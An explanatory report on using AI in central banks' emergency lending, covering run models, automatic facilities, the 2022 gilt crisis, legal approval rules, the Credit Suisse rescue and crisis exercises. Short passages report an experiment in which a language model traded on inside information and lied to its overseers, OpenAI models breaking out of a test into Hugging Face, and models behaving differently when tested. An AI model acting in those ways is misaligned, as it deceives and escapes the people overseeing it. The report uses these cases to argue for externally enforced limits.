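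Breeden (2026), speaking as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent "is unlikely to be realistic". She was referring to agents that trade and make payments, not to a central bank's own lending. She also cited evidence that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, so a crisis that lasts only minutes is still a forecast.

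Authorities can also slow the market down. In the flash crash of 2010, simple trading algorithms made American share prices fall faster by withdrawing from the market together. Exchanges now halt trading after large falls, and Breeden suggests similar circuit breakers for AI traders. But a bank can't easily halt withdrawals, because depositors who can't get their money will assume the bank is failing.

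### A model of investors who can run or stay

Danielsson and Uthemann analyse the effect of AI with a model of many investors, some human and some AI. All choose at the same moment whether to run, by selling or withdrawing, or to stay. The financial system's strength is the share of investors whose departure would break it. An investor who runs gets zero. One who stays pays a cost, *c*, and receives a larger benefit, *b*, if there is no crisis. With *c* at 4 and *b* at 10, an investor who stays gains 6 if the system survives and loses 4 if it doesn't.

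Each investor's best choice depends on what the others do, and each has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the system's strength. An investor on the borderline between leaving and staying treats every share of others leaving as equally likely. If the system breaks when 40 percent leave, this investor sees a 40 percent chance that the system survives. The expected benefit of staying is then 0.4 × 10 = 4, which equals the cost. The crisis threshold is therefore *c*/*b*, or 40 percent. A system that breaks when 35 percent leave will fail, because everyone expects too many others to leave.

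AI changes three things in this model. First, it gives investors more accurate private estimates. This does not move the threshold, so runs become no more likely, but they become more complete because investors all make the same choice. When estimates are vague, some investors run from a system that survives and others stay in one that fails.

AI also makes investors faster, which the model represents as a better chance of getting out. AI investors who run always succeed. Humans succeed with probability *p*, and those who fail are in the same position as if they had stayed. If *μ* is the share of investors that are AI, the threshold is

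(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *μ*) × *p* + *μ*].

With *p* at 50 percent, the threshold is 20 percent when all investors are human, 30 percent when half are AI and 40 percent when all are AI. A system that breaks when 25 percent leave would survive in the first case and fail in the other two. Slow investors protect the system by accident, because some of them try to leave and can't.

Finally, AI systems may learn from the same data and so react to the same signals. Danielsson and Uthemann rely on a 2002 result by the economist Christian Hellwig. He showed that if shared information is accurate enough compared with private information, a financial system of the same strength can end up with everyone staying or everyone running, and the theory doesn't determine which. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI makes shared information more important, but they don't measure this effect. Their point about better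 private estimates has the opposite implication, since those estimates make a single outcome more likely.

The model therefore supports the claims that faster exits make crises more likely and that better information makes runs more complete. It does not represent how long a crisis takes, so the forecast of crises lasting minutes is the authors' judgement. Their claims that AI will be least reliable in a crisis, and that it will smooth out small shocks while amplifying large ones, are also judgements.

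The model also has no central bank, but one is easy to add. Suppose half the investors are AI and a facility can replace the money of 10 percent of investors. If all investors are sure the facility will open in time, the threshold falls from 30 to 20 percent. If they see only a 50 percent chance, the threshold falls only to 25 percent. (Danielsson and Uthemann write that an automatic facility would "raise the cut-off", but in their model a higher threshold means more crises, so the facility has to lower it.) This is a good argument for making a believable commitment in advance, but it leaves open whether a person or a machine should carry it out.

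### Automatic facilities and linked AI systems

Danielsson and Uthemann propose two kinds of automatic facility and expect central banks to need both. The simpler one opens when a market indicator passes a set level. Banks, and perhaps other large firms in important markets, could then borrow cash or securities on collateral terms and haircuts fixed beforehand. In the other, "strategic" facility, the central bank's AI system looks for weaknesses, tests possible interventions and chooses one. The system would then act by itself or with an official watching.

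The central bank's system would test an intervention by querying the firms' AI systems through direct software links. It might ask how each would react if the central bank bought long-term bonds. It would then add up the answers, send back the combined effect and ask again, until the answers stopped changing. The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario was a similar exercise with firms' staff. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI links would be faster and allow more than its two rounds. Firms would not have to hand over their data, and the authorities could learn in advance how large a shock would make many systems sell at once.

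The answers might be misleading, however. A firm that wants support has a reason to let its system exaggerate how much the firm would sell, and Breeden mentions evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. During a crisis, asking about bond purchases would also reveal to every firm that the central bank is considering them. The links therefore look more useful for planning in calm periods. The Bank of England is already working with the BIS and Germany's Bundesbank on simulated markets, to find out which features of AI agents make them move as a herd. Simulations avoid the problem of firms exaggerating, though simulated traders may not behave like real ones.

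The strategic facility also fits badly with the paper's claim that AI is least reliable when the decision matters most. A fixed trigger avoids this problem because an ordinary program can compare a price with a threshold without using AI.

### Four designs compared

The response times below are rough estimates, and assume that the collateral is already in place.

| Design | Time to respond | Likely error | How to stop it |
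|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives advice, officials decide each case | Hours to days | Help comes too late, or officials accept bad advice | Officials refuse |
| Officials open a pre-arranged facility | Minutes to hours once they decide | They open it late, or it offers the wrong kind of help | Officials close it and the short loans fall due |
| A rule opens the facility | Seconds | A false alarm, or a crisis the indicator misses | A spending cap, an expiry time and an off switch |
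| An AI agent chooses and acts | Seconds to minutes | An action nobody foresaw | Limits on money and permissions, enforced by a separate system |

For the two fast designs, the cap matters more than the off switch, because the switch doesn't recover money already lent. If a faulty facility lends $1 billion a minute and an official takes 15 minutes to notice, it will have lent $15 billion. With a cap of $5 billion, it stops after five minutes even if nobody is watching.

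### The Bank of England's purchases in 2022

The Bank of England's purchases of government bonds, known as gilts, are an example of a limited intervention. The main account is by Bank staff, so it isn't an independent evaluation, and it mentions no AI system.

British pension funds had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which hold gilts so that the value of a pension fund's assets moves with the pensions it owes. Many LDI funds had borrowed against their gilts. On 23 September 2022 the government announced its new budget plans, gilt prices fell sharply, and lenders demanded more collateral. The LDI funds had to sell gilts because pension funds could not provide more cash fast enough, and the sales pushed prices down further. In the three trading days to 28 September, 30-year gilt yields rose 1.3 percentage points, about three times as much as in any comparable period before.

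*Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes the Bank's purchases, which began that day. The Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts in each of 13 daily auctions, £65 billion in all, and said it would stop on 14 October. On 10 October it doubled the daily limit for the last five auctions, and the next day it added inflation-linked gilts. It stopped on schedule after buying £19.3 billion, less than a third of what it had first offered.

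The Bank of England started selling the gilts on 29 November 2022 and finished on 12 January 2023. It let dealers bid for the gilts they wanted, rather than selling a fixed amount each day, and normally accepted only prices above the middle of the market range. It could also hold back any gilt whose price had just dropped. The sales raised £23.1 billion, according to the Bank's *Asset Purchase Facility Quarterly Report*. This was about £3.8 billion more than the value of the purchases, but the profit doesn't prove that the intervention was well designed, because gilt prices recovered.

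A rule could probably have started the purchases a little earlier, since the rise in yields was so extreme. But other parts of the response would have been hard to write into a rule, such as the choice to buy assets rather than lend. Central banks normally prefer to lend, because the borrower keeps the risk of the asset and the loan has an end date. In this case the LDI funds needed to reduce their debts, so the Bank judged that loans wouldn't help. An automatic lending facility would have attracted few borrowers even if it had opened on time.

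The choice of indicator would have mattered too. Yields had already moved by a record amount when the Bank stepped in, but the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for 30-year gilts did not peak until 11 October. Triggers based on these two measures might have fired on different days.

The Bank also had to change its plan. By 10 October, about 80 percent of the £13 billion of gilts that LDI and pension funds had sold were inflation-linked, which the Bank had not been buying. Dealers had absorbed these gilts until the dealers ran out of capacity. Quoted prices became so unreliable that the Bank used the closing yields from 10 October to cap what it would pay. It learned about the remaining sales partly by talking to the funds and dealers. An AI adviser could have analysed the trading data to identify which gilts the funds had borrowed against, but it would also have needed the information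 from those conversations.

Alexander and colleagues credit the quick start partly to preparation. Staff had been designing a tool for a gilt market crisis before this one happened, so they did not have to invent the auctions in three days. Hernández de Cos called the Bank's response a "blueprint", The Standard reported, but he doubted that strict limits would be believable in a larger and longer crisis. Traders who expect the central bank to extend its deadline have no reason to hurry.

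### Preparing loans before anyone needs them

The Bank of England has since built a lending facility for insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds. *Contingent NBFI Repo Facility (CNRF)* (2024), the Bank's explanatory note, leaves the decision to open it with officials. Once it is open, every member can borrow against gilts at one announced price, up to its own limit, so members don't have to outbid each other for cash. The Bank expects most loans to last one or two weeks. It does not promise to lend to firms that haven't signed up in advance.

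That condition is a weakness so far. Applications opened in January 2025, and the Bank of England's *Report on the Bank's official market operations March 2025–February 2026* (2026) shows that by the end of February 2026 the Bank had admitted two firms and was processing six more. By then it had never opened the facility. Risk.net's *Pension funds hesitate over BoE's buy-side repo facility* reports that pension funds now borrow less and dislike the paperwork. Only firms with large gilt holdings can join, and Simmons & Simmons' *Bank of England opens Contingent NBFI Repo Facility for applications* gives the threshold as £2 billion. An AI trigger would not fix any of these problems, because opening the facility a few minutes sooner doesn't help a fund that isn't a member.

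Banks are much better prepared. By 27 February 2026 they and other eligible firms had placed £677 billion of collateral with the Bank of England or made it ready for delivery. The Bank's market operations were using £213 billion of that, which left £464 billion to borrow against. Most of the collateral is residential mortgages. Preparation matters most for assets like these because the Bank may audit the data, review the legal documents and assess the risk before it accepts a pool of loans. It then applies a haircut of between 15 and 57 percent, compared with 0.5 to 16.5 percent for government bonds.

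An AI adviser can help with these checks over several weeks before a crisis, while there is still time to catch its mistakes. Officials would then already know roughly how much a bank can borrow on the night the crisis comes. SVB, by contrast, spent its last afternoon trying to move bonds to the Fed.

The Bank of England requires regular test loans of £100,000 from its discount window. Even a well-prepared bank, however, should contact the Bank before noon to get a loan the same day, according to *Update to Discount Window Facility pricing* (2026). A central bank that wants to respond in minutes should probably remove such delays before it considers automating the lending decision.

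### Objections to committing in advance

Critics of automatic facilities worry most about moral hazard. An automatic facility makes a loan certain, and a fund that is certain of a loan can hold less cash. In the model above, a facility worth 10 percentage points lowers the threshold by 10. If firms respond by cutting their own reserves until the system's strength also falls by 10 points, the benefit disappears. There are already signs of a related problem. The Standard's *Banks rush to swap higher-risk credit assets for BoE cash* reports that the riskiest class of collateral the Bank of England holds against six-month loans has doubled over the past year to £17.8 billion. A former Bank official told Reuters that accepting too much of this collateral could encourage bad lending.

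Supporters can reply that the terms matter more than the trigger. A loan that costs more than borrowing in normal times is a poor substitute for holding cash, and large haircuts leave most of the risk with the borrower. Regulators also have to make firms hold enough cash beforehand. After the gilt crisis, they acted jointly to make LDI funds more resilient. The Bank is still considering minimum collateral requirements for gilt lending and plans to set out its preferred package in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (2026). This reply is reasonable, but it means an automatic facility depends on regulation that may arrive years later.

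Traders might also push the market to a known trigger. Suppose a central bank promises to buy a bond at 90 cents on the dollar once its price falls to that level. The price is now 91 cents, and a fund wants to sell bonds with a face value of $1 billion, which would normally push the price down to 85 cents. The fund can sell a few bonds to reach the trigger and then sell the rest to the central bank at 90 cents, making almost $50 million more than it would by selling at 85 cents. If the central bank pays only 85 cents, the gain disappears.

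The Bank of England used a version of this defence in 2022. For ordinary gilts, it set a secret minimum yield relative to the market before each auction. Funds that urgently needed to sell offered low prices, while others stayed away or had their offers rejected. The Bank's average discount was small, however, with the average yield it accepted at each auction ranging from 0.5 basis points below the market's to 5 above. It later published some information about rejected offers, because sellers needed to know what price the Bank would accept.

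Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI systems won't coordinate on a strategy that is profitable only if prices fall past the point where the central bank steps in. This deterrent works only if the systems know roughly where that point is, so keeping it secret would weaken the proposal. But Danielsson and Uthemann also warn that AI traders could learn to get around trading halts and other fixed rules, and a fixed trigger for lending seems open to the same problem. A compromise would be to publish who can borrow, against what collateral and up to what limit, but keep the exact trigger secret and base it on several indicators. Lending is also harder to exploit than asset purchases, because a trader who deliberately triggers the facility gets only an expensive loan, though the trader may still profit if the announcement raises prices.

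Any given alarm is likely to be false because real emergencies are rare. In a year of 250 trading days, a trigger that misfires on 0.4 percent of them opens the lending facility by mistake once. If a real emergency comes once a decade, about ten of every eleven openings are false. A false alarm does little harm through the lending itself if borrowing is expensive, since hardly anyone will borrow. But the opening could frighten investors who take it as news of a crisis. Requiring two different signs of trouble, such as a fall in prices and a surge in withdrawals, would reduce false alarms but might miss some real emergencies.

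The last objection is that an automatic facility makes central banks less vague about whom they will help. They are often vague on purpose, so that no firm can count on a rescue. But in the extended model, vagueness weakens the protection. If investors see a 50% chance of help, the threshold falls by only half as much as it would if help were certain. Central banks can promise loans against good collateral on published terms and still be vague about rescuing banks that have run out of it.

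### Why an agent needs limits it cannot change

A fixed rule can be badly designed, but testers can run it on past prices and calculate the most it could lend, which they can't do for an AI agent that chooses its own actions. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model told to obey securities law and maximise profit traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. Neither case involved a central bank, but in both the system went beyond what the people in charge had authorised. Breeden also warns that trading agents' objectives could drift from their original goals.

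The payment system should therefore reject any lending above the $5 billion cap, because instructing the agent to stay below it is not enough. The agent should also have no means of changing the cap, the list of accepted collateral or the expiry time. Governments already impose external limits like these on central bankers. The fund that holds the Bank of England's gilts has a maximum size agreed with the Treasury, and *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2023) records their agreement to reduce that maximum once the Bank had sold the gilts it bought temporarily.

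On present evidence, the best candidate for full automation is a small overnight loan, made under a fixed rule against government bonds that the central bank already holds. The central bank can't use such a rule to judge whether the borrower is solvent, so it has to rely on the haircut on the bonds for protection. Meanwhile, an AI adviser could work on the larger decision, which officials would still make.

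The cap should depend on how long those officials need. SVB's customers asked to withdraw more than $5 billion an hour, so giving a committee two hours would have required a loan of more than $10 billion, less any cash the bank still had. If a bank has placed too few bonds with the central bank to secure a loan of the size needed, the committee will have less time and should know this before the run starts.

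## Who may decide and who answers for the decision

Officials who have reached a view within two hours may still lack the power to act on it. Some emergency loans need a finance minister's consent or can go ahead only if other central bankers don't object. The evidence here consists of legal texts and one rescue, of Credit Suisse in 2023, in which no AI adviser is publicly known to have taken part. Nobody appears to have studied how blame falls on central bankers who follow or override AI advice.

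### Who must approve a loan

American law treats ordinary and exceptional loans differently. SVB needed only an ordinary loan from the discount window, where one of the Fed's twelve regional Reserve Banks judges whether a bank is in "generally sound financial condition". The Federal Reserve's *Availability and terms of credit* (2022), part of its lending regulation, also lets weaker banks borrow at a higher rate. If a bank has too little capital, the Reserve Bank can normally lend to it for no more than 60 days in any 120. To lend for longer, it must consult the Fed's Board of Governors or have the Fed's chair or the head of the bank's federal regulator certify in writing that the bank is viable.

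The programme that the Fed announced on 12 March 2023 relied on a different power, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. Under the text the Federal Reserve publishes, at least five Board members must vote for such a programme, and the Treasury Secretary must approve it beforehand. If fewer than five members are available, as few as two can act, according to the Federal Reserve's guidance page *Emergency Credit*. Such a programme can't be set up to save a single company, and at least five borrowers must be eligible.

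In Britain, the Bank of England can lend within its published facilities without the Treasury's authorisation, but needs it for any emergency liquidity assistance. HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding on financial crisis management* (2025) calls the Treasury's responsibility for public money "absolute", whatever the amount. In a serious threat to stability, the Treasury can order the Bank to lend to a firm that the Bank considers insolvent. The Bank then acts as the Treasury's agent, and the Treasury covers the Bank's losses.

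In the euro area, each national central bank makes its own emergency loans and bears the risk. Under the ECB's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024), the bank must inform the ECB beforehand if the total will exceed €500 million. Above €2 billion, the ECB's Governing Council may review the loan and has 24 hours to prohibit it if it would interfere with monetary policy. The national central bank can lend overnight in the meantime if the financial system is in danger.

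| | US discount window | US emergency programme | UK emergency assistance | Euro area emergency assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A Reserve Bank | Five Board members | The Bank proposes, the Treasury authorises | The national central bank, unless two-thirds of the Governing Council objects |
| Finance ministry's consent | No | Yes | Yes | Not under the agreement |
| Solvency | Generally sound, for the cheapest loans | Evidence that the borrower is not insolvent | The Bank's judgement, which the Treasury can override | Four capital ratios, or a credible plan to restore them |
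| Collateral | To the Reserve Bank's satisfaction | A lending value for every asset | The Bank proposes terms, which the Treasury can change | Enough to protect the national central bank |
| Disclosure | Borrowers and amounts after about two years | Terms within seven days | Ministers inform Parliament, in confidence at first if they order a secret loan | Optional, and only for the country as a whole |

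### Findings that an AI system can inform but not make

The law assigns each finding to an office. An AI system holds no office, but it can inform the people who do. Under the Fed's regulation, evidence of solvency may include a certificate from the borrower's chief executive, audited accounts, or "other information" that the Fed determines to be relevant. An AI estimate could count as other information, but somebody at the Fed would have to determine that it was relevant and answer for that choice. If a chief executive knowingly lies in the certificate, the loan becomes repayable at once and the executive faces referral to law enforcement, but such penalties would not deter an AI model.

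The adviser also has to assess solvency as the law defines it. In the worked example, the 75 percent was the chance that the bank's assets would eventually cover its debts. For an American emergency programme, a borrower counts as insolvent if it is in insolvency proceedings, if it has generally failed to pay its undisputed debts over the past 90 days, or if the Fed determines that it is insolvent. A bank with worthless loans could meet neither of the first two criteria and so not count as insolvent under them.

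The euro area's test uses reported figures. To pass, a bank needs three measures of capital to be at least 4.5, 6 and 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. It also needs a leverage ratio of at least 3 percent, a requirement the ECB added in 2024 that ignores risk weights. Because the test uses reported figures, a bank can pass even if an AI adviser thinks it is probably insolvent. The adviser's estimate still matters, because passing allows the central bank to lend but doesn't oblige it to. A bank that fails the ratios can qualify if it has a "credible prospect" of restoring its capital within 24 weeks. Judging that prospect requires a forecast, so an AI adviser could help by examining the bank's plan.

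Credit Suisse's reported capital ratio was misleading. In 2017 the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, let the parent bank use a "regulatory filter" that softened the effect of a change in how it valued its subsidiaries. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) reports that without the filter, the parent bank's capital ratio would have fallen from 10 percent at the end of 2019 to 5 percent by the third quarter of 2022, well below its required minimum. An AI adviser that used only the official ratio would have classed the bank as having enough capital.

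### How Switzerland changed the rules during a rescue

In October 2022, after a journalist's tweet set off speculation about Credit Suisse, customers withdrew more than CHF 100 billion. Swiss law did not provide for a public liquidity backstop, a state guarantee that lets the central bank lend more than a bank's collateral supports. By 1 November the authorities had concluded they might need to create one under emergency powers. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, planned a meeting for 4 November, but the finance minister called it off, partly because Credit Suisse feared the public's reaction. The bank decided three times that autumn not to draw emergency loans, partly because of the stigma of taking them.

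On Wednesday 15 March 2023, the chairman of Saudi National Bank, a large shareholder in Credit Suisse, publicly ruled out investing more. Withdrawals sped up again. By 4 p.m. the authorities were meeting UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, whose chairman gave them a page of conditions for a takeover. At about 9 p.m. Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for emergency liquidity assistance, which the central bank approved the next morning.

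On Thursday the Federal Council created the backstop by an emergency ordinance that took effect at 7 p.m., three days before the government published it. To fund the guarantee, the government asked a small parliamentary committee, the Finance Delegation, to approve CHF 100 billion. The inquiry reports that the central bank provided more than CHF 88 billion of emergency liquidity that month and that this was not enough.

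UBS wanted cash without collateral, a state guarantee against losses and long-term relief from capital and liquidity rules. The authorities said they could meet some of these conditions only in part and others not at all. On Sunday 19 March, UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse for about CHF 3 billion, with a state guarantee for up to CHF 9 billion of losses. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about CHF 16 billion of AT1 bonds, which are meant to absorb losses when a bank is in trouble. These bondholders received nothing, although shareholders, who normally take losses first, received something.

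The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) concluded that the authorities had applied emergency law lawfully and prevented a global financial crisis. It blamed the bank's managers for the collapse, but also criticised FINMA's filter and the poor flow of information within government. But in October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court held in a partial ruling that the order to write down the bonds was unlawful, because neither the bonds' terms nor the emergency ordinance gave FINMA a sufficient basis for it. FINMA said it would appeal.

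### What political authority added

In *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, Danielsson gives another reason, besides the need for democratic legitimacy, why AI should not decide how to resolve a severe crisis. The practical objectives emerge only during the negotiations, often from knowledge nobody has written down.

The Credit Suisse rescue supports both points. It took CHF 16 billion from bondholders, and a court later found that even the regulator lacked the authority to do that. No adviser could have supplied that authority. An AI system working on Wednesday morning also could not have known UBS's conditions, because UBS's chairman presented them that afternoon and UBS then extended them.

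But the rescue had less political authority behind it than Danielsson suggests. He writes that Switzerland changed the law in an emergency session of parliament, but the government did it by ordinance. When parliament met in April, its lower house refused to approve the guarantees, which were already binding. Ministers could also cause delay, as the cancelled meeting in November shows.

The argument settles who must decide, but an adviser can still do a lot of useful work, as Danielsson accepts. In January 2023 Swiss officials began comparing the economic costs of bankruptcy, a takeover and temporary state ownership, but they had not finished when the crisis broke in March. An AI adviser might have helped them finish, and it could have found the idea of a backstop in the government's own files. It would have learned little from the informal talks, which officials called "non-meetings", that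 the finance minister and the central bank's chairman held with the heads of the banks. The inquiry itself could not establish what they had discussed at most of them.

### When approval is real

An official's approval is a real decision only if she could have decided otherwise. To have that choice, she needs the power to refuse, enough time, access to the evidence and a workable alternative. The British memorandum comes close to providing all of these. The Treasury can refuse to authorise a loan, the Bank must give it the information early enough for a "fully informed decision", and the Treasury can ask the Bank to develop other options.

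In autumn 2022, members of the Swiss government had the power to act and several weeks to think, but they lacked the evidence because the finance minister, fearing leaks, briefed them without written documents. The inquiry concluded that they could not fully carry out their role. An AI system whose reasoning they could not follow would have left them in a similar position.

Suppose a minister learns at 11 p.m. that an AI adviser estimates a 75 percent chance that a bank is solvent and recommends lending it $20 billion. Nobody in the room can say which of the bank's assets the estimate depends on, and staff have prepared documents only for the loan. Her signature would satisfy the law without adding any judgement. She would be much better placed to decide if staff brought the custodian's list of collateral, explained the most important facts, and had a smaller loan and a plan for closing the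 bank ready. Before signing, she can ask what will happen in the next hour if she refuses; if nobody knows, she has no real alternative.

Requiring more signatures does not solve this. If five Board members all rely on the same AI estimate, their votes may reflect only one opinion. In Britain, the Treasury might trust the Bank's judgement of solvency while the Bank trusts the model, so the two approvals would look like checks on each other even though both depended on the model.

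### Blame for following and for overriding

Danielsson expects private firms to blame the AI and tell regulators they had no idea. A central bank could make the same excuse. Danielsson and Uthemann ask who is accountable when an authority's AI provides crucial input to a human decision, and warn that the system may be unable to produce an explanation for a judge. Existing law makes accountability fairly clear for emergency loans, because the people who hold the powers must justify their use, and a model's recommendation would be a poor justification to give Congress.

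Fear of blame can distort an official's decision about whether to follow AI advice. Suppose she is 60 percent sure that the advice is wrong, and a mistake either way would harm the public equally. She should override it. But if the advice turns out to be right, there will be a record that she ignored a written warning, which might damage her career twice as much as following wrong advice. If following wrong advice does 1 unit of damage to her career, her expected damage is 0.6 if she follows the advice and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if she overrides it. If she considered only her career, she would override the advice only when she was more than two-thirds sure it was wrong. This differs from automation bias because she has checked the advice and doubts it.

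Officials might also reject good advice to protect themselves if they expect newspapers to ridicule a central bank for letting a machine lend public money. An authority should therefore say in advance that it will hold officials to the same standard whether or not they follow the AI adviser. They must show that they checked what they could and had reasons that fitted the evidence.

### What to record

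Officials can meet that standard only if they write down their reasons before they know the outcome. The table shows a possible record for the invented $20 billion request.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their times | Cash at 21:40, from the central bank's books; collateral at 20:15, from the custodian; loan values from 31 December, from the borrower, unchecked |
| Model and question | Supplier, version, settings and the exact wording of the request |
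| Recommendation | Lend $20 billion; 75 percent chance that the bank is solvent |
| Officials' first estimates | 40, 45 and 70 percent, written before they saw the advice |
| Decision and reasons | Lend $16.8 billion at 23:50, because nobody could check the loan values that night |
| Dissent | One member wanted to lend the full amount, fearing that less would not stop the run |
| Legal findings | Who judged the bank solvent, who consented and when |
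| Later outcome | Repayment or loss, and what the collateral fetched, added on fixed dates |

American law requires the Federal Reserve Board to report to Congress within seven days of authorising emergency assistance. The report must include the Board's justification, the amount and terms of the assistance, the value of the collateral and the expected cost to taxpayers, and the Board must send updates every 30 days. The required items do not include the advice that officials received, so a reviewer could not tell from them whether an AI system had influenced the loan.

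The Swiss finance minister reasonably feared leaks, but a central bank can keep a record and restrict who sees it. When the British Treasury orders a secret loan, it immediately tells the chairs of two parliamentary committees in confidence, and the order goes before Parliament once secrecy is no longer needed. A decision record could be disclosed in the same way. Officials may still write more defensively if they know others will read it, which is a reason to keep the entries short and factual.

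### Reviewing the decision fairly

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. In experiments that the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated the same choice as worse when they learned that it had ended badly. A reviewer should therefore read the record up to the moment of decision before looking at the outcome. The reviewer should ask whether the figures were the latest available, whether officials checked the ones that could have changed the answer, whether their reasons fit the evidence, and whether they had a real alternative. Everyone already knows the outcome of a famous failure, so it helps to set these questions before any crisis.

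Outcomes are more useful for judging the adviser, if there are enough cases. One insolvent borrower does not discredit an estimate that the borrower was 75 percent likely to be solvent, because a quarter of borrowers with that estimate should prove insolvent if the adviser is well calibrated. If 10 of 20 such borrowers proved insolvent, the adviser would almost certainly be overconfident, since a well-calibrated adviser would see 10 or more insolvencies only about 1.4 percent of the time. Few central banks make 20 comparable emergency loans in a generation, so they would have to pool their records. They should include refusals and loans that went well, because a review that starts only after a disaster would miss poor decisions that happened to turn out well.

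The Swiss inquiry shows that reviewers can answer these questions separately. It found FINMA's filter lawful but inappropriate, and it praised the result of the rescue but criticised how ministers received their information. The inquiry took 18 months and involved 79 hearings and more than 30,000 pages of material.

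## Rehearsing a crisis with the AI adviser

Emergency loans are too rare to give officials much practice, so many authorities run crisis simulation exercises, in which officials respond to an invented crisis as information arrives. An authority could use an exercise to practise working with an AI adviser or to measure whether the adviser improves decisions, but an exercise that works well for practice is poorly suited to measurement. The evidence here comes from simulations, none of which measured the effect of AI advice on an emergency loan.

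### How an exercise works

The Toronto Centre, which trains financial supervisors, has run more than 120 crisis exercises since 2008. The World Bank had run 39 by the end of 2020, and *The World Bank Crisis Simulation Exercise Handbook* (Lee, 2023) explains its method. Officials sit in separate teams. Each team acts as one decision-maker, such as the central bank governor or the finance minister, and has one email account. A control team writes the scenario and plays everyone else, including bank managers, journalists and foreign supervisors.

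The control team sends messages it wrote in advance. In one of Lee's samples, inspectors tell the head of supervision that bad loans at Bank A may be as high as 40 percent of its lending, not the reported 15 percent, and that its capital ratio would fall from 18 percent to 9.2 percent. Every team then reads a newspaper story about the bank's health, but only the head of supervision has the inspectors' figures and must decide whom to tell. About 25 prepared messages typically lead to several hundred in all over four to eight hours, during which weeks or months may pass in the scenario.

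The controllers answer in character, so the teams' actions change the story. Two groups that received the same prepared messages ended up in different crises. In a debrief, usually the next day, the organisers reveal the problems they had planned, and participants compare these with what they understood at the time. The organisers then study the emails to see who knew what and when. The World Bank doesn't allow face-to-face meetings between teams during the exercise, so that the emails form a complete record.

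In one exercise, the control team planned an easy opening problem, a small bank that clearly had to close. The officials neglected it because they were absorbed by a cut in a partner country's credit rating. A controller posing as a journalist asked about rumours, and eventually the control team had to propose a solution itself. An AI adviser that kept a list of unanswered messages might have helped.

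### Two exercises on failing banks

In February 2025, authorities from Morocco, Mauritania, Tunisia and the West African Monetary Union rehearsed the failure of Banque Soleil, a fictional Moroccan group with seven foreign subsidiaries. The BIS's Financial Stability Institute ran the exercise with the consultancy Oliver Wyman. About 80 people, including central bank governors and their deputies, took part in three rounds of roughly three hours each, according to the institute's *Cross-border crisis simulation exercise in Northwest Africa* (2025). A neutral observer followed each authority with a checklist, and role players acted as finance ministers, bank executives and investors.

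In the second round, the authorities had to decide whether to give emergency liquidity assistance. About half the jurisdictions lent. The rest refused, mainly because they doubted the local bank's solvency or saw no credible recovery plan. In the third round, a fictional international bank offered to buy the whole group. Most authorities favoured the offer, but some preferred a local buyer, so the sale fell through and the group broke up.

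The Financial Stability Institute concluded that the authorities should have started coordinating earlier and that they sometimes evaluated their options superficially. Most also gave little thought to a company that provided shared services to most of the group's banks, although breaking up the group would almost certainly have disrupted those services. Officials acted in a more orderly way in the one jurisdiction that had a detailed playbook for early intervention.

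A year earlier, 17 central banks, supervisors and deposit insurers from seven Latin American countries had rehearsed another bank failure. The Financial Stability Institute's *Cross-border Crisis Simulation Exercise in Latin America* (2024) judged their strategies sound but found that the authorities had concentrated on domestic solutions. An AI adviser could reinforce this focus if it works for one central bank and has access only to that bank's files. A useful rehearsal would check whether the adviser mentions the consequences abroad.

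### AI as author, actor or adviser

It isn't clear whether any authority has used AI to write the scenario, play market participants or advise officials in a financial crisis exercise. People wrote the scenarios and played the roles in the World Bank and Northwest African exercises, though the World Bank uses natural language processing (software that analyses text) to study the emails afterwards. Authorities have often kept their exercises secret for fear of alarming markets, so some may have tried more than they have published.

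A language model could save a control team a lot of writing, since the team may have to play more than 30 characters. But improvised replies are risky even when people write them. Lee recalls dropping entire storylines because a controller had given them away, so a person should approve each AI-written reply before it goes out. The model that writes the scenario should also come from a different supplier than the adviser, because an adviser may be unusually good at solving a puzzle written by a copy of itself.

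Researchers have used AI to play market participants in experiments that involved no officials, such as Anand and colleagues' investment game. The closest comparison between AI and people in a crisis exercise is mostly about geopolitics. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same briefings and lists of possible actions that groups of students at American universities had received in four exercises. Three of the exercises were about international tensions and one was about a wildfire.

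In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of decisions. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time. Agreement may have fallen partly because the wildfire exercise, which produced the most agreement, had no second round.

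Agreement with students does not measure good judgement, and no team combined students with AI. The models' explanations, which are more relevant to crisis exercises, emphasised stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning. A model with this tendency would be poor at playing a hedge fund betting against a bank or a manager hiding losses.

Having AI advise officials is the easiest of these uses to justify. Araujo, Bruno and colleagues list supervision and payment oversight among the activities for which central banks are exploring or using generative AI, in *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*. Officials who use an AI system in their ordinary work will probably turn to it in a crisis, so they should practise with it.

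### Why practice is a poor measurement

Lee insists that officials should treat an exercise as practice, or even as a game. If they think somebody is testing them, they give textbook answers, hide what they don't know and put off decisions by asking for more information. They might also check an AI adviser's advice more carefully than they would in a real crisis.

Practice exercises are also hard to score. The controllers keep making the crisis worse until the officials' solutions fail, so a bad ending doesn't imply bad decisions. They respond differently to each team, so no two teams face quite the same problem. Afterwards, officials may know how to question the adviser and find its sources, but nobody will know whether using it made their decisions better or worse.

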